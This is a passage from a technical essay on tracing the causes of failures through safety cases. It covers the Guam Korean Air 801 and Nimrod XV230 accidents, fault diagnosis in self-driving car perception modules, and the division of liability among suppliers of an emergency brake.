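Investigators who lack trustworthy probabilities can still use a safety argument by looking for the claim in it that turned out to be false. Two aircraft accidents show what an assurance record can and cannot reveal afterwards, because one involved a warning system with no written safety case and the other an aircraft with a very poor one. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on Guam, where officials had switched off almost all of a system that warns of low-flying aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan. Neither was autonomous, since the warning system only alerted air traffic controllers and a crew flew the Nimrod. Zotov (2021), in *Safety Cases*, advises accident investigators that they may need to be familiar with such documents when they look into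 a corporate failure.

### Working backwards from a failure

*Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) describes a method for investigating failures using safety cases. The investigator starts with the safety case as it stood before the failure, or reconstructs the argument if nobody wrote it down. They assume that the top claim was false and work backwards through the claims beneath it, comparing each assumption and piece of evidence with what happened. When they find a false claim, they check what else depended on it, including the safety arguments of other systems that made the same assumption. Engineers then correct the argument and change the system so that the corrected argument holds.

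Greenwell and colleagues separate lessons from recommendations. A lesson identifies a part of the argument that nobody may rely on any more, such as the assumption that a controller will see any warning on a screen. A recommendation is a suggested repair, such as adding an audible alarm. The developer may reject the repair as impractical, but the lesson still applies, and the developer must fix the argument some other way.

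The method assumes that a failure shows the safety argument was flawed. This assumption is too strong for claims about rates, such as the emergency brake's 7% allowance, which a single miss does not disprove. An investigator who assumes that some claim must be false may blame one that was true, so "every claim held" has to remain a possible finding.

### The warning system at Guam

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system (MSAW) is software that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 1977. It takes each aircraft's altitude from radar, looks up the highest ground in that area and adds a margin, usually 500 feet. If the aircraft is below the resulting height, or soon will be, the software alerts a controller, who has to contact the crew. Greenwell and colleagues pieced together the FAA's unwritten argument for the system from technical descriptions, accident reports and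 communications with FAA officials.

Before 1977 the argument assumed that controllers would notice low aircraft themselves because their radar screens displayed altitudes. A crash near Miami in 1972 showed that this assumption was false. The screens did not show the terrain, and a number on a screen did not necessarily attract the controller's attention. The FAA responded with MSAW, and the claim became that an automated alert is enough to notify the controller. In January 1995 a small aircraft crashed in Georgia after the tower had received four alerts. The alerts had appeared only on a screen, and the controller was busy with other duties. The word "alert" had been too vague, so the next version of the claim required both a visible and an audible warning.

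Greenwell and colleagues work through these alerts in detail but only sketch the part of the argument that failed at Guam, which concerned the system's settings. Most of the evidence for completing it comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The crew therefore had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet and then above 1,440 feet until they passed set points. The captain went below both heights too early, and the Boeing 747 hit Nimitz Hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check what he was doing. It listed the FAA's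 intentional inhibition of MSAW as a contributing factor.

Greenwell and Knight, in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, trace how this inhibition came about. The Guam system covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar and produced many nuisance alarms, warnings about aircraft in no danger. In March 1993 local managers, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center prepared settings, meant to be temporary, that suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles. The settings went into use in February 1995 and left warnings active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and entirely over the sea.

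The argument for the Guam system can then be set against the accident evidence:

| Claim | Evidence from the accident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar supplies the aircraft's altitude | Radar data recorded the early descent | Held |
| The software recognises a dangerous descent | In a simulation without the inhibited zone, it gave a warning 64 seconds before impact | Held |
| The software checks aircraft wherever they might hit the ground | The settings suppressed all warnings near the island | Failed |
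| The controller notices a warning | There was no timely warning to notice | Untested |
| Controllers reach the crew in time | The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight | Untested |
| The crew responds | The crew largely ignored callouts from the cockpit's own warning system | Untested |

The claim about coverage failed because it rested on a false claim that changes to the settings would preserve the protection. Greenwell and Knight report that the FAA let 193 sites adjust their settings to reduce nuisance alarms, with little oversight and no instructions on how to keep the inhibited zones small. An investigator who stopped at the coverage claim would have repaired Guam and left the other sites alone. The FAA looked further after the accident and found two wrongly configured systems among 192 and a previously unknown inhibited zone in South Carolina. Even so, five months after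 the Guam accident, a Learjet crashed at a Houston airport where the software used a minimum height of 100 feet instead of 402.

The last three rows of the table show a limit of the method. Once one claim in a chain has failed, the accident does not directly test the claims after it. In findings that the FAA reproduces in *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the NTSB concluded that a warning would probably have alerted the radar controller, and that 64 seconds was enough time for him to tell the tower, for the tower to tell the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. But the controller had failed to monitor the flight after handing it over, and the captain had not reacted properly to a cockpit warning. The simulation shows that there would have been a warning, but not how people would have responded. The inhibition was a but-for cause of the crash only if the controller, the tower and the crew would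 all have acted correctly in about a minute.

The argument also omits the claim that nuisance alarms are rare enough for people to keep listening. In 1996, after a crash in Maryland, investigators found that someone had covered an MSAW loudspeaker with heavy paper, apparently because of nuisance alarms. Greenwell and colleagues leave that accident out of their worked example, although it seems to be the one most similar to Guam. Greenwell and Knight suggest that the Korean Air crew may have ignored the cockpit callouts because such systems were known for nuisance messages over Guam. If so, the protections on the ground and in the aircraft shared a weakness and were not independent.

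Greenwell and colleagues count seven accidents between 1972 and 1998 in the history of the system, and judge that only three revealed anything new. They hypothesize that with their method at most those three would have happened. Caution is warranted, partly because they reconstructed the argument knowing how each accident had happened, which makes the weak claims much easier to see. At Guam, an FAA inspector also noted the inhibition in July 1995, but listed it as an "informational" item and recommended no action. Another inspection in May 1997 did not mention it. A written safety case might have made it clearer why the inhibition mattered, but somebody would still have had to act on the inspector's note.

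It would at least have saved the investigators some work. Tim Kelly and John McDermid observe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety cases leave assumptions implicit, so anyone assessing a later change has to do a lot of "detective work". EUROCONTROL (2008), the European air traffic organisation, has since published an outline safety case for altitude warnings that air traffic services can use as a starting point.

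### The Nimrod's open hazards

The Nimrod did have a safety case. The aircraft caught fire during a routine mission over Helmand on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, said that an exposed hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. The pipe was part of the cross-feed, a duct that carries hot air between the engines.

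Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records that the government had asked Haddon-Cave to examine the safety case and assess where responsibility lay. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had written the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found it full of errors and said it had missed the key dangers.

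Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* gives Haddon-Cave's detailed criticisms of BAE Systems. The company had left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work on them unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk rating. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work properly and that they could sign it off.

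The Nimrod's safety case therefore contained an entry for the place where the fire started, whereas the Guam investigators had no such entry. But it would have been a weak lead, because an unfinished assessment is a useful clue only when most of the others are finished. Suppose the list had 100 hazards, each equally likely to have destroyed the aircraft, and the investigator knew that the cause was one whose assessment was unfinished. If 40 assessments were unfinished, each of those hazards would have a 2.5% probability of being the cause, up from 1%. If only two were unfinished, the probability for each would be 50%.

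The errors elsewhere in the safety case made matters worse. Investigators use a good record to rule out components as much as to suspect them, but a closed entry can't rule one out if the assessment behind it may be wrong. The misleading handover also obscured who was responsible for the remaining work. The project team and QinetiQ had reason to believe nothing important remained, while BAE Systems had a list of hazards that still needed attention.

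BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This need not contradict Haddon-Cave's account, because one can be confident that fuel reached a hot pipe without knowing which part leaked. A proper assessment of H73 would have identified the fuel tanks and couplings close to the duct, how often each type leaked and where the pipe was exposed. That information could have prevented the fire. If it hadn't, investigators would have had a short list of parts that might have leaked.

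### Doubts recorded before an accident

People who already believe that a system is safe can easily write a safety case by looking only for evidence that agrees with them. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this. In their manifesto for the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they call for a systematic search for defeaters, the stated reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers may even build a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, and see whether they can answer it.

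*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) covers two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For Guam, it could have been "the settings suppress warnings over the whole island". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as "the inspector who passed the system did not check for inhibited zones". The claim might still be true, but the inspection would no longer support it. Engineers then have to answer the doubt with evidence, change the system or openly accept the remaining risk.

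Such doubts seem to be common. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, 2005) reports a significant number of logical fallacies in three safety cases. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning as well as the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, because engineers have had no standard way of searching for them. Without one, a short list of defeaters could result from either a good system or a cursory search.

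A recorded doubt can give investigators a lead if it is specific enough. From "H73: Open", they can see where someone stopped working, but they would know what to inspect and test if the entry read "The cross-feed pipe is hot enough to ignite fuel where its insulation ends, and nobody has checked which couplings are nearby". It also helps to know who answered the doubt, when, and on what evidence. The July 1995 note helped in this way at Guam because it showed that the FAA had known about the inhibition for two years, although it could not show that the inhibition caused the crash.

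A recorded doubt only gives investigators a place to start. The Guam and Nimrod accidents are famous because people died, and in both cases somebody had written down the relevant problem beforehand. Nobody has a matching list of recorded doubts that never led to an accident, so these two cases do not show how often doubts point to the right component. Investigators may also stop at the first recorded doubt that fits, when the real cause is something nobody thought of.

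Companies may have a reason to keep their doubts off the record. After an accident, a court may order a company to hand over its records, and an unanswered doubt in them shows that the company knew of a danger and sold the system anyway. A competitor that never looked for doubts has no such record. But a doubt with a good answer is evidence of care, and an assessor who follows Assurance 2.0 would be suspicious of a case that records no doubts. Companies may therefore be more tempted to record a doubt and close it too early than to leave it out.

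Neither accident is good evidence that fear of liability led engineers to leave doubts out of the record. The inspector at Guam wrote the inhibition down, and BAE Systems left H73 open on its own list. Afterwards, the FAA did not act on the note, and BAE Systems misled its customer about how complete the work was. It is hard to find out how often engineers leave doubts out, because an unrecorded doubt usually comes to light only through a witness or an old email. Regulators could reduce the temptation by penalising a company more heavily for concealing a doubt than for recording an unresolved one.

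### When a claim fails but no component does

The MSAW software at Guam suppressed warnings because it was configured to, so the false claim in the safety argument was about maintenance. Soon after the crash, the trade magazine FlightGlobal reported a fault in the software, but NTSB investigators described the inhibition as "neither a fluke nor a malfunction", according to Greenwell and Knight. Replacing the software with a new copy would have changed nothing if the settings stayed the same. The FAA had done nearly that in April 1996, when it installed new software with the same inhibited zone.

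In Georgia the false claim was about an interface. The software detected the aircraft and the screen displayed four alerts, but nothing ensured that the controller would look at the screen. In the Nimrod, a cross-feed pipe was hot because it was designed to carry hot air. A leaking coupling may well have been faulty, but aircraft fuel systems sometimes leak, and the safety of this one depended on leaked fuel not reaching anything hot enough to ignite it. That is a claim about how two components are arranged, and an engineer could test each separately without finding the danger.

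A component can also fail without making any claim false. The glideslope at Guam was out of service, but the FAA had notified crews, and the published procedure allowed them to land without it. An investigator who only searched for broken equipment would have found the glideslope first. The outage was part of the reason the approach was difficult, but the argument that the crew could land safely that night did not depend on the glideslope.

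The result also depends on which safety argument the investigator uses. MSAW exists because crews sometimes fly too low, so its safety argument starts from the assumption that the captain has erred, and tracing the accident through it leads to the people who managed the settings. The safety argument for the approach relies on the crew to follow the published heights, so tracing the accident through that one leads to the captain. Both results are correct, and the NTSB included both in its conclusions. An investigator who reconstructs only one of these arguments will find only one of the failures, so a supplier whose component is under suspicion has good reason to ask who chose the argument.

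## Singling out the faulty module in a self-driving car's perception

The Guam and Nimrod investigators could only look for the false claim after the aircraft were lost. A self-driving car can collect evidence about the components of its perception system, called modules, while it drives, because several of them cover the same stretch of road and their outputs should agree. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) developed a way to infer which module is wrong from disagreements between their outputs. They wanted cars to react to faults on the road, but they also suggest that a regulator could use the results to trace the steps behind an accident and perhaps determine who was responsible.

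### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

A self-driving car may have a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each has a detection module that lists the obstacles ahead. If the lidar's list contains a pedestrian and the camera's list is empty, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, since the camera may have missed a real person or the lidar may have reported one who isn't there.

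If the radar also reports the pedestrian, suspicion falls on the camera. That conclusion is safe on two conditions. At most one module may be faulty, and the tests must be sound, meaning that a comparison passes when both modules are right and fails when exactly one is wrong. The results would then look like this:

| Faulty modules | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
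| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and radar, with the same error | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Comparing the outputs of a camera, a lidar and a radar can't distinguish a faulty camera from an error shared by the lidar and radar, because the camera disagrees with the other two in both cases. If the lidar and radar both report a pedestrian who isn't there, an investigator who trusts the majority will blame the camera, which was right. Repeating the comparisons won't help, because they don't check any module against what was actually on the road.

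### From test results to a faulty module

Antonante and colleagues represent such a system as a diagnostic graph. One side lists the failure modes, which are the ways a module or its output can go wrong, such as the camera missing an obstacle. The other side lists the tests, and a line joins each test to the failure modes it covers. The graph also contains rules that engineers know in advance, for example that a module is faulty if its output is wrong.

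The simplest of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Let C, L and R stand for the camera, lidar and radar modules, with a value of 1 for a faulty module and 0 for a sound one. If the camera disagrees with both of the others, the problem is:

minimise C + L + R, subject to C + L ≥ 1 and C + R ≥ 1

Each condition requires at least one faulty module to explain a failed test. Setting C to 1 satisfies both conditions with one fault. Setting L and R to 1 would also satisfy both, but with two faults. The algorithm selects the camera only because it treats explanations with fewer faults as more likely.

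Another algorithm replaces this preference with probabilities. It searches for the most probable combination of faults using a factor graph, a diagram that breaks one large probability calculation into small pieces. It needs a prior probability for each fault, as in the taxiing aircraft example, and each test's probabilities of detecting a fault and of raising a false alarm. In Antonante and colleagues' recommended formula, the probability that a test passes is the product of (1 − detection probability) for every fault that is present and (1 − false-alarm probability) for every fault that is absent.

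With invented figures of 90% for detection and 2% for false alarms, a comparison of two modules would pass about 96% of the time when both are right, 10% when one is wrong and 1% when both are wrong. The 1% is doubtful because if both modules miss the same pedestrian, their lists match and the comparison will almost always pass. The formula treats two faults as two separate chances to notice a problem, so it suits independent errors much better than shared ones.

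Antonante and colleagues also trained graph neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to predict the faults directly from the test results.

### How many faults can the tests locate?

Diagnosability concerns whether the available tests can, even in principle, identify the faulty component. The theory goes back to 1967, when Preparata, Metze and Chien studied computers whose processors test one another. In their model, a working processor reports its test results correctly, but a faulty one may report anything. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) applied this theory to self-driving cars in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*.

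A system of n units is t-diagnosable if every possible set of test results identifies all the faulty units, as long as there are no more than t of them. This holds if and only if the system meets three conditions:

1. n ≥ 2t + 1.
2. At least t other units test each unit.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units tests more than p units outside the group.

Locating t faults takes at least 2t + 1 units. Suppose two of four units are faulty. When the units test one another, each pair may pass its own members and fail the other two. The results would be the same if the other pair were faulty, so no calculation can tell which pair is at fault. Locating two faults therefore takes at least five units, and locating one takes at least three, which is why the car needed the radar.

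Locating faults takes enough tests as well as enough units. Suppose five units form a ring in which each tests only the next. Unit 1 fails unit 5's test, and every other unit passes. Unit 1 may be the only faulty unit, or units 1 and 2 may both be faulty, with unit 1 wrongly passing unit 2. Five units could be enough to locate two faults, but with so few tests the ring can locate only one.

Unlike the processors, perception modules don't all perform the same computation, so the 2020 paper uses looser consistency checks. A module that estimates motion from video can reject an image that is too dark. A map can contradict a satellite position that puts the car in the water. One example system uses 11 modules to work out where the car is. That many modules would allow up to five faulty ones to be identified, but the tests between them guarantee this only when no more than one is faulty.

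The guarantee also depends on how good the tests are. Antonante and colleagues calculated it in 2022 for the obstacle-detection system they used in their experiments:

| Assumption about each test | Failure modes it is always possible to identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything it covers is wrong | 5 |
| It may pass if everything it covers is wrong | 3 |
| It may pass if anything it covers is wrong | 0 |

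The middle assumption is the natural one for comparing two detectors, because it allows them to make the same mistake. The table counts failure modes, and in this system a wrong module always has at least two, one in the module and one in its output. A guarantee for three failure modes therefore covers only one wrong module. Engineers can calculate this number before a car goes on sale, so they could include it and the assumption behind it in the assurance case. A court would then know whether the car's tests could have supported the conclusion drawn from them.

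Tests over time add information, because an obstacle should not vanish between two images unless it has left the sensor's view. In the 2020 paper's example, three modules each produce an output 100 times a second. At any one instant, the tests can locate one fault. Over 0.02 seconds there are three instants, and with additional tests between them the system can locate three faults. A module that is wrong at three instants counts as three faults, so the three could be three modules that are wrong once or one module that is wrong throughout. Two modules that stayed faulty for the whole period would count as six faults, which exceeds the limit. Tests over time help little when a detector never reports the pedestrian, because its output is then consistent.

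### Ten driving scenarios in a simulator

In 2022, Antonante and colleagues tested their algorithms in a driving simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and a fusion module that merges the detectors' lists of obstacles. Each module's list could omit an obstacle, include one that wasn't there, misplace one by more than 2.5 metres or assign one to the wrong class. The researchers used eighteen tests to compare the lists in pairs.

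The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in different weather. The car ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. This produced 1,650 snapshots, of which Antonante and colleagues kept 165 for the final test. They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One blames everything that a failed test covers. The other ranks the modules by reliability (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and blames the lower-ranked module in each failed test. The percentages show how often each method correctly judged whether a particular fault was present:

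| Method | Outputs | Modules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72% | 83.03% | 93.30% |
| Best graph neural network | 96.46% | 81.97% | 92.84% |
| Reliability ranking | 94.65% | 85.61% | 92.39% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.69% | 83.18% | 91.06% |
| Blame everything covered | 89.09% | 72.12% | 84.85% |

The factor graph had the best overall accuracy and took only 0.8 milliseconds per snapshot. But accuracy on outputs is easy to overrate because wrong outputs were rare. The published results imply about 146 output faults in 1,980 judgements, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been about 93% accurate. The factor graph found 67% of the output faults, and 85% of those it reported were real.

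Someone investigating an accident would care more about the modules, where the reliability ranking came first. Its lead over the factor graph was 17 of 660 judgements, too few to show that it is better. Still, this fixed rule, which always selects the lower-ranked module as the faulty one, did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. It would be of very little use in court, because it selects the camera whenever the camera disagrees with another module, regardless of what happened.

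Antonante and colleagues labeled a module faulty whenever its output was wrong. A fusion module that correctly merges two wrong lists therefore counts as faulty too, although an investigator would want to know where the error began. The labels also ignore error allowances, so a miss within the 7% that SMIRK's specification permits would count as a fault.

Adding tests between successive snapshots raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.60%. The best precision on outputs, meaning the share of reported faults that were real, rose from about 90% to 97%. Fewer false fault reports are useful in attribution, even if the method finds hardly any more faults. All these results come from the scenarios used for training, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar roads.

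Antonante and colleagues tested one new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor reported a camera fault. The report came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs in varied light and weather, the warning came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

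In the original run, though, the warning stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar and the camera missed it. Their lists matched, so the test passed. When the deer came back into the radar's view, the radar's output again conflicted with the camera's. If the lidar was still missing the deer at that point, a majority vote would have identified the radar as faulty, even though it was the only sensor that was right.

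### When sensors share a cause

A common-cause fault makes several components fail through a single cause. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In its introductory example, a car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000, and showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops. But if a common-cause fault made two sensors miss together in just 1 encounter in 10,000, the probability would be ten times higher, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the fault.

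Independence matters just as much for attribution. Suppose each sensor is wrong in 1 moment in 1,000, and the camera reports a pedestrian while the lidar and radar report nothing. If errors are independent, a camera error is about 1,000 times as likely as a joint error by the other two. Now suppose the test results are the same, but mud covers both the lidar and the radar in 1 moment in 2,000. A camera error is then only twice as likely as a joint error, so there is a one in three chance that the camera was right.

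Engineers disagree about how independent the sensors are. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that sensor errors are close to independent, since bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, while metal objects may confuse a radar but not a camera. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but expect different mistakes. The camera may miss an object, whereas the lidar may report one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its light. If so, the two would disagree and a comparison would detect the problem, but it would be wrong to conclude that only one of them was faulty.

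*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), lists rain, snow, condensation and dirt among the causes of faults that can affect cameras, lidars and radars alike. The neural networks that interpret the data may also share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that such networks cannot be assumed to be independent, even when they use different data sources, although its findings do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

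Sometimes the fault lies in the recorded alignment between sensors rather than in any one sensor. If a knock turns the lidar slightly on its mount, the lidar still measures distances correctly and the camera still takes good pictures, but they place the same pedestrian in different positions. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drifts of this kind particularly insidious, because the car keeps operating while its sensors slowly become inconsistent. Asking whether the camera or the lidar failed would be a mistake, much as in the Georgia crash, where both the software and the screen worked.

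### Diagnosis without a third sensor

Diagnostic graphs need modules that overlap, and extra sensors are expensive. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) instead predict how a sensor would perform on a set of reliability tests under each possible fault. One such prediction is how many recognisable points an image should contain. Their method then compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault.

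If two possible faults would produce similar results, the robot can move in a way that makes the results differ. In one demonstration, a space robot with camera-based navigation turns to tell whether its sensor is damaged, the scene is moving, or the view has too few features. A car can't repeat its approach to a pedestrian after a collision, but an investigator might use the same idea to choose which tests to run on the recovered sensor. The method avoids the cost of extra sensors, but it assumes that there is only one fault at a time, so it doesn't address simultaneous faults.

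In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026) estimate a camera's state (sound, degrading, faulty or recovering) from a sequence of images instead of judging each image alone. This raised the balanced accuracy of fault detection (the average of the success rates on faulty and sound images) by 3 to 8 percentage points. In tests with artificial faults, the estimate lagged 3 to 6 images behind the fault. In rain, it sometimes misclassified brief flickers from droplets as a lasting fault. An investigator who needs to know whether the camera failed before or after the pedestrian appeared should therefore check the original images as well as the estimate.

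Identifying the faulty module requires a recording. The monitoring system in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) saves the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs when it detects that perception models disagree. A recorder that relied only on disagreement would save nothing when every model missed the same pedestrian. A separate monitor in the system also starts a recording when a scene looks unusual, which may catch some of these cases.

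Researchers also now have better material for testing such methods. Possenti and colleagues released 94 programs that add artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, and label every altered image or scan with the fault and the part of the sensor it affects. Engineers could use these labels to measure how often a diagnostic method identifies the right part. But the programs handle each type of sensor separately and add at most one labelled fault at a time, so testing a method on one cause that affects several sensors would take more work.

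### SETA and the effect of altered inputs

Comparing two modules works only when their outputs describe the same thing. In many systems, the modules instead form a chain, each using the previous one's output. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, test such chains by altering the input and checking how each module's output changes. They don't need to know the correct output, only a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for the original and altered inputs should be related. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph should not cause a detector to find new objects in it.

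Their main example is a camera system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects beside the track, and when it finds a speed sign or certain kinds of signal, it passes the image to one of five classifiers that read it. SETA records which modules run and what each of them produces, first for the original image and then for the altered one. A module deviates if it breaks any of its relations, and the system counts as having failed if any module deviates. Two calculations follow:

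failure contribution = failures in which the module deviated ÷ all failures

attribution score = the module's failure contribution ÷ the sum of all modules' contributions

Suppose 100 altered images cause a failure. The detector deviates in 80 of them and the speed-sign classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, which normalize to attribution scores of 67% and 33%.

Chowdhury and D'Souza altered railway photographs with simulated snow, frost, fog, blur and other disturbances. The detector had the highest score for all ten disturbances they report. For fog, it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for a signal classifier. By definition, the scores for each disturbance should add up to 1, but those for fog add up to 0.85 and those for changes in brightness to 1.05. The scores therefore can't be read as shares of the blame, but they suggest that the detector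 is the module to examine first.

In a second experiment, three image classifiers worked side by side. SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points but narrowly misidentified the worst. It chose a custom-built network, with an estimated accuracy of 81.33%, but that network's actual accuracy was 80.00%, and another's was 79.84%. A third experiment, on software that reads text in photographs, measured how stable the results were but had no chain of modules through which to trace a fault.

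Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their attribution as correlational, not causal. One reason is that a module may deviate because of its input. If fog makes the detector draw a poor box around a speed sign, the classifier gets a bad image and may misread it. Both modules deviate and both scores rise, although a better classifier might not have helped. One could test this by giving the classifier the original image and keeping everything else the same.

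SETA's counting method can also blame a later module for an earlier one's failure. The railway detector breaks its relations if it finds new objects in the altered image, but not if it loses old ones, so missing a signal in the fog breaks none of them. The signal classifier then never runs, and SETA counts this against the classifier if another module has deviated on the same image. For a train, missing a signal is probably more dangerous than detecting an extra object, yet these relations would not attribute the miss to the detector.

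Under SETA, a classifier fails if its answer changes when the picture gets brighter, even if the vehicle would have behaved the same way. Engineers can use SETA to learn which modules are fragile in fog before an accident happens, but not to determine whether a fragile module caused a particular collision.

### One network from sensors to steering

Some driving systems may have no such modules to compare. In an end-to-end design, one neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Under the 2t + 1 rule, t can only be zero when n = 1, so a single unit can't locate any fault in itself. Chowdhury and D'Souza point out that testing a system only from end to end can reveal failures but can't attribute them to its internal parts.

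An investigator can still distinguish a fault in the network from one in the sensors or brakes. The sensors may have delivered bad data, or the brakes may not have carried out a correct command. The investigator can still compare camera, lidar and radar data if the car records it before the network combines it. If the sensors and brakes worked correctly and the car drove into a pedestrian, the fault lies in the network. But with the emergency brake, the investigator could also ask whether the perception model had failed to detect the pedestrian or the planner had failed to respond. An end-to-end network may contain no separate list of obstacles to check for this. Its internal layers also have no specifications of their own, so an investigator cannot establish a fault in any of them.

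An investigator can still run metamorphic tests on the network as a whole, for example by brightening the pedestrian's coat or removing the rain in the recording of the collision and checking whether the network now brakes. If it brakes only for the brighter coat, the network is probably weak at recognising dark clothing, and the next thing to examine is the training data. The test identifies a condition in which the network fails, which may be enough to repair it, but does not show which part of the network failed.

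Designers could restore some of the lost evidence by training the network to list the obstacles it has found as well as to drive. A list that included the pedestrian would show that perception had worked and the decision was wrong only if the braking command depended on the list. A network can produce both from the same images without using one for the other. A separate detector would provide an independent list, but it would show only what the network could have detected, not whether the network used that information.

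Engineers have a harder time deciding what to repair in a system without separate modules. It may be easier to establish who made the faulty component, because a single company may have trained everything between the sensors and the brakes.

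## Dividing liability for an emergency brake among its suppliers

Carmakers often buy sensors, software and brakes from different companies. If an emergency brake fails, the carmaker may have to compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the suppliers whose parts contributed. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) proposes a method for calculating each supplier's share. The companies could write this method into their contracts before any accident.

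### The brake as a set of equations

The example is an emergency brake with a speedometer, a radar and a control unit. The radar reports closeness, which is one divided by the distance to an obstacle, so its reading rises as the car approaches. The control unit multiplies the two readings and adds a calibration constant to get the braking force.

Aryan and colleagues describe this with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The true speed, the true closeness and the constant come from outside the model, and the equations determine the two readings and the force. Each component has one equation for its specification and another for how the delivered part behaves:

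| Component | Specified output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer | True speed | True speed + 10 |
| Radar | True closeness | True closeness + 10 |
| Control unit | Speed reading × radar reading + constant | The same + 10 |

If all three outside values are 10, a brake built to specification applies a force of 10 × 10 + 10 = 110. The delivered sensors both read 20, so the delivered brake applies 20 × 20 + 10 + 10 = 420. Failure here means braking too hard, with a force of 250 or more, which the actuators cannot tolerate. The failure set contains every system state that meets this condition. The depth of a failure is the distance from the actual state to the nearest edge of that set, here 420 − 250 = 170.

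To test a component, Aryan and colleagues replace its actual equation with the specified one and recalculate everything that depends on it. A group of components is a but-for cause if three conditions hold:

1. The system failed.
2. It would not have failed if every component in the group had met its specification.
3. No smaller part of the group would have been enough.

Repairing only the speedometer gives 10 × 20 + 10 + 10 = 220, which avoids the failure, and so does repairing only the radar. Repairing only the control unit gives 410, which doesn't avoid it. The speedometer and the radar are therefore each a cause, while the control unit is not, even though it also broke its specification. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this difference with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot flies drunk but the plane dives because the maintenance crew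 left a worn part in place. The pilot did not cause the dive, though he might deserve to lose his licence for flying drunk.

The calculation starts from the true speed and closeness. An investigator can't take these from the logs of faulty sensors and would have to get them from tyre marks, video or another recorder.

### From causes to shares

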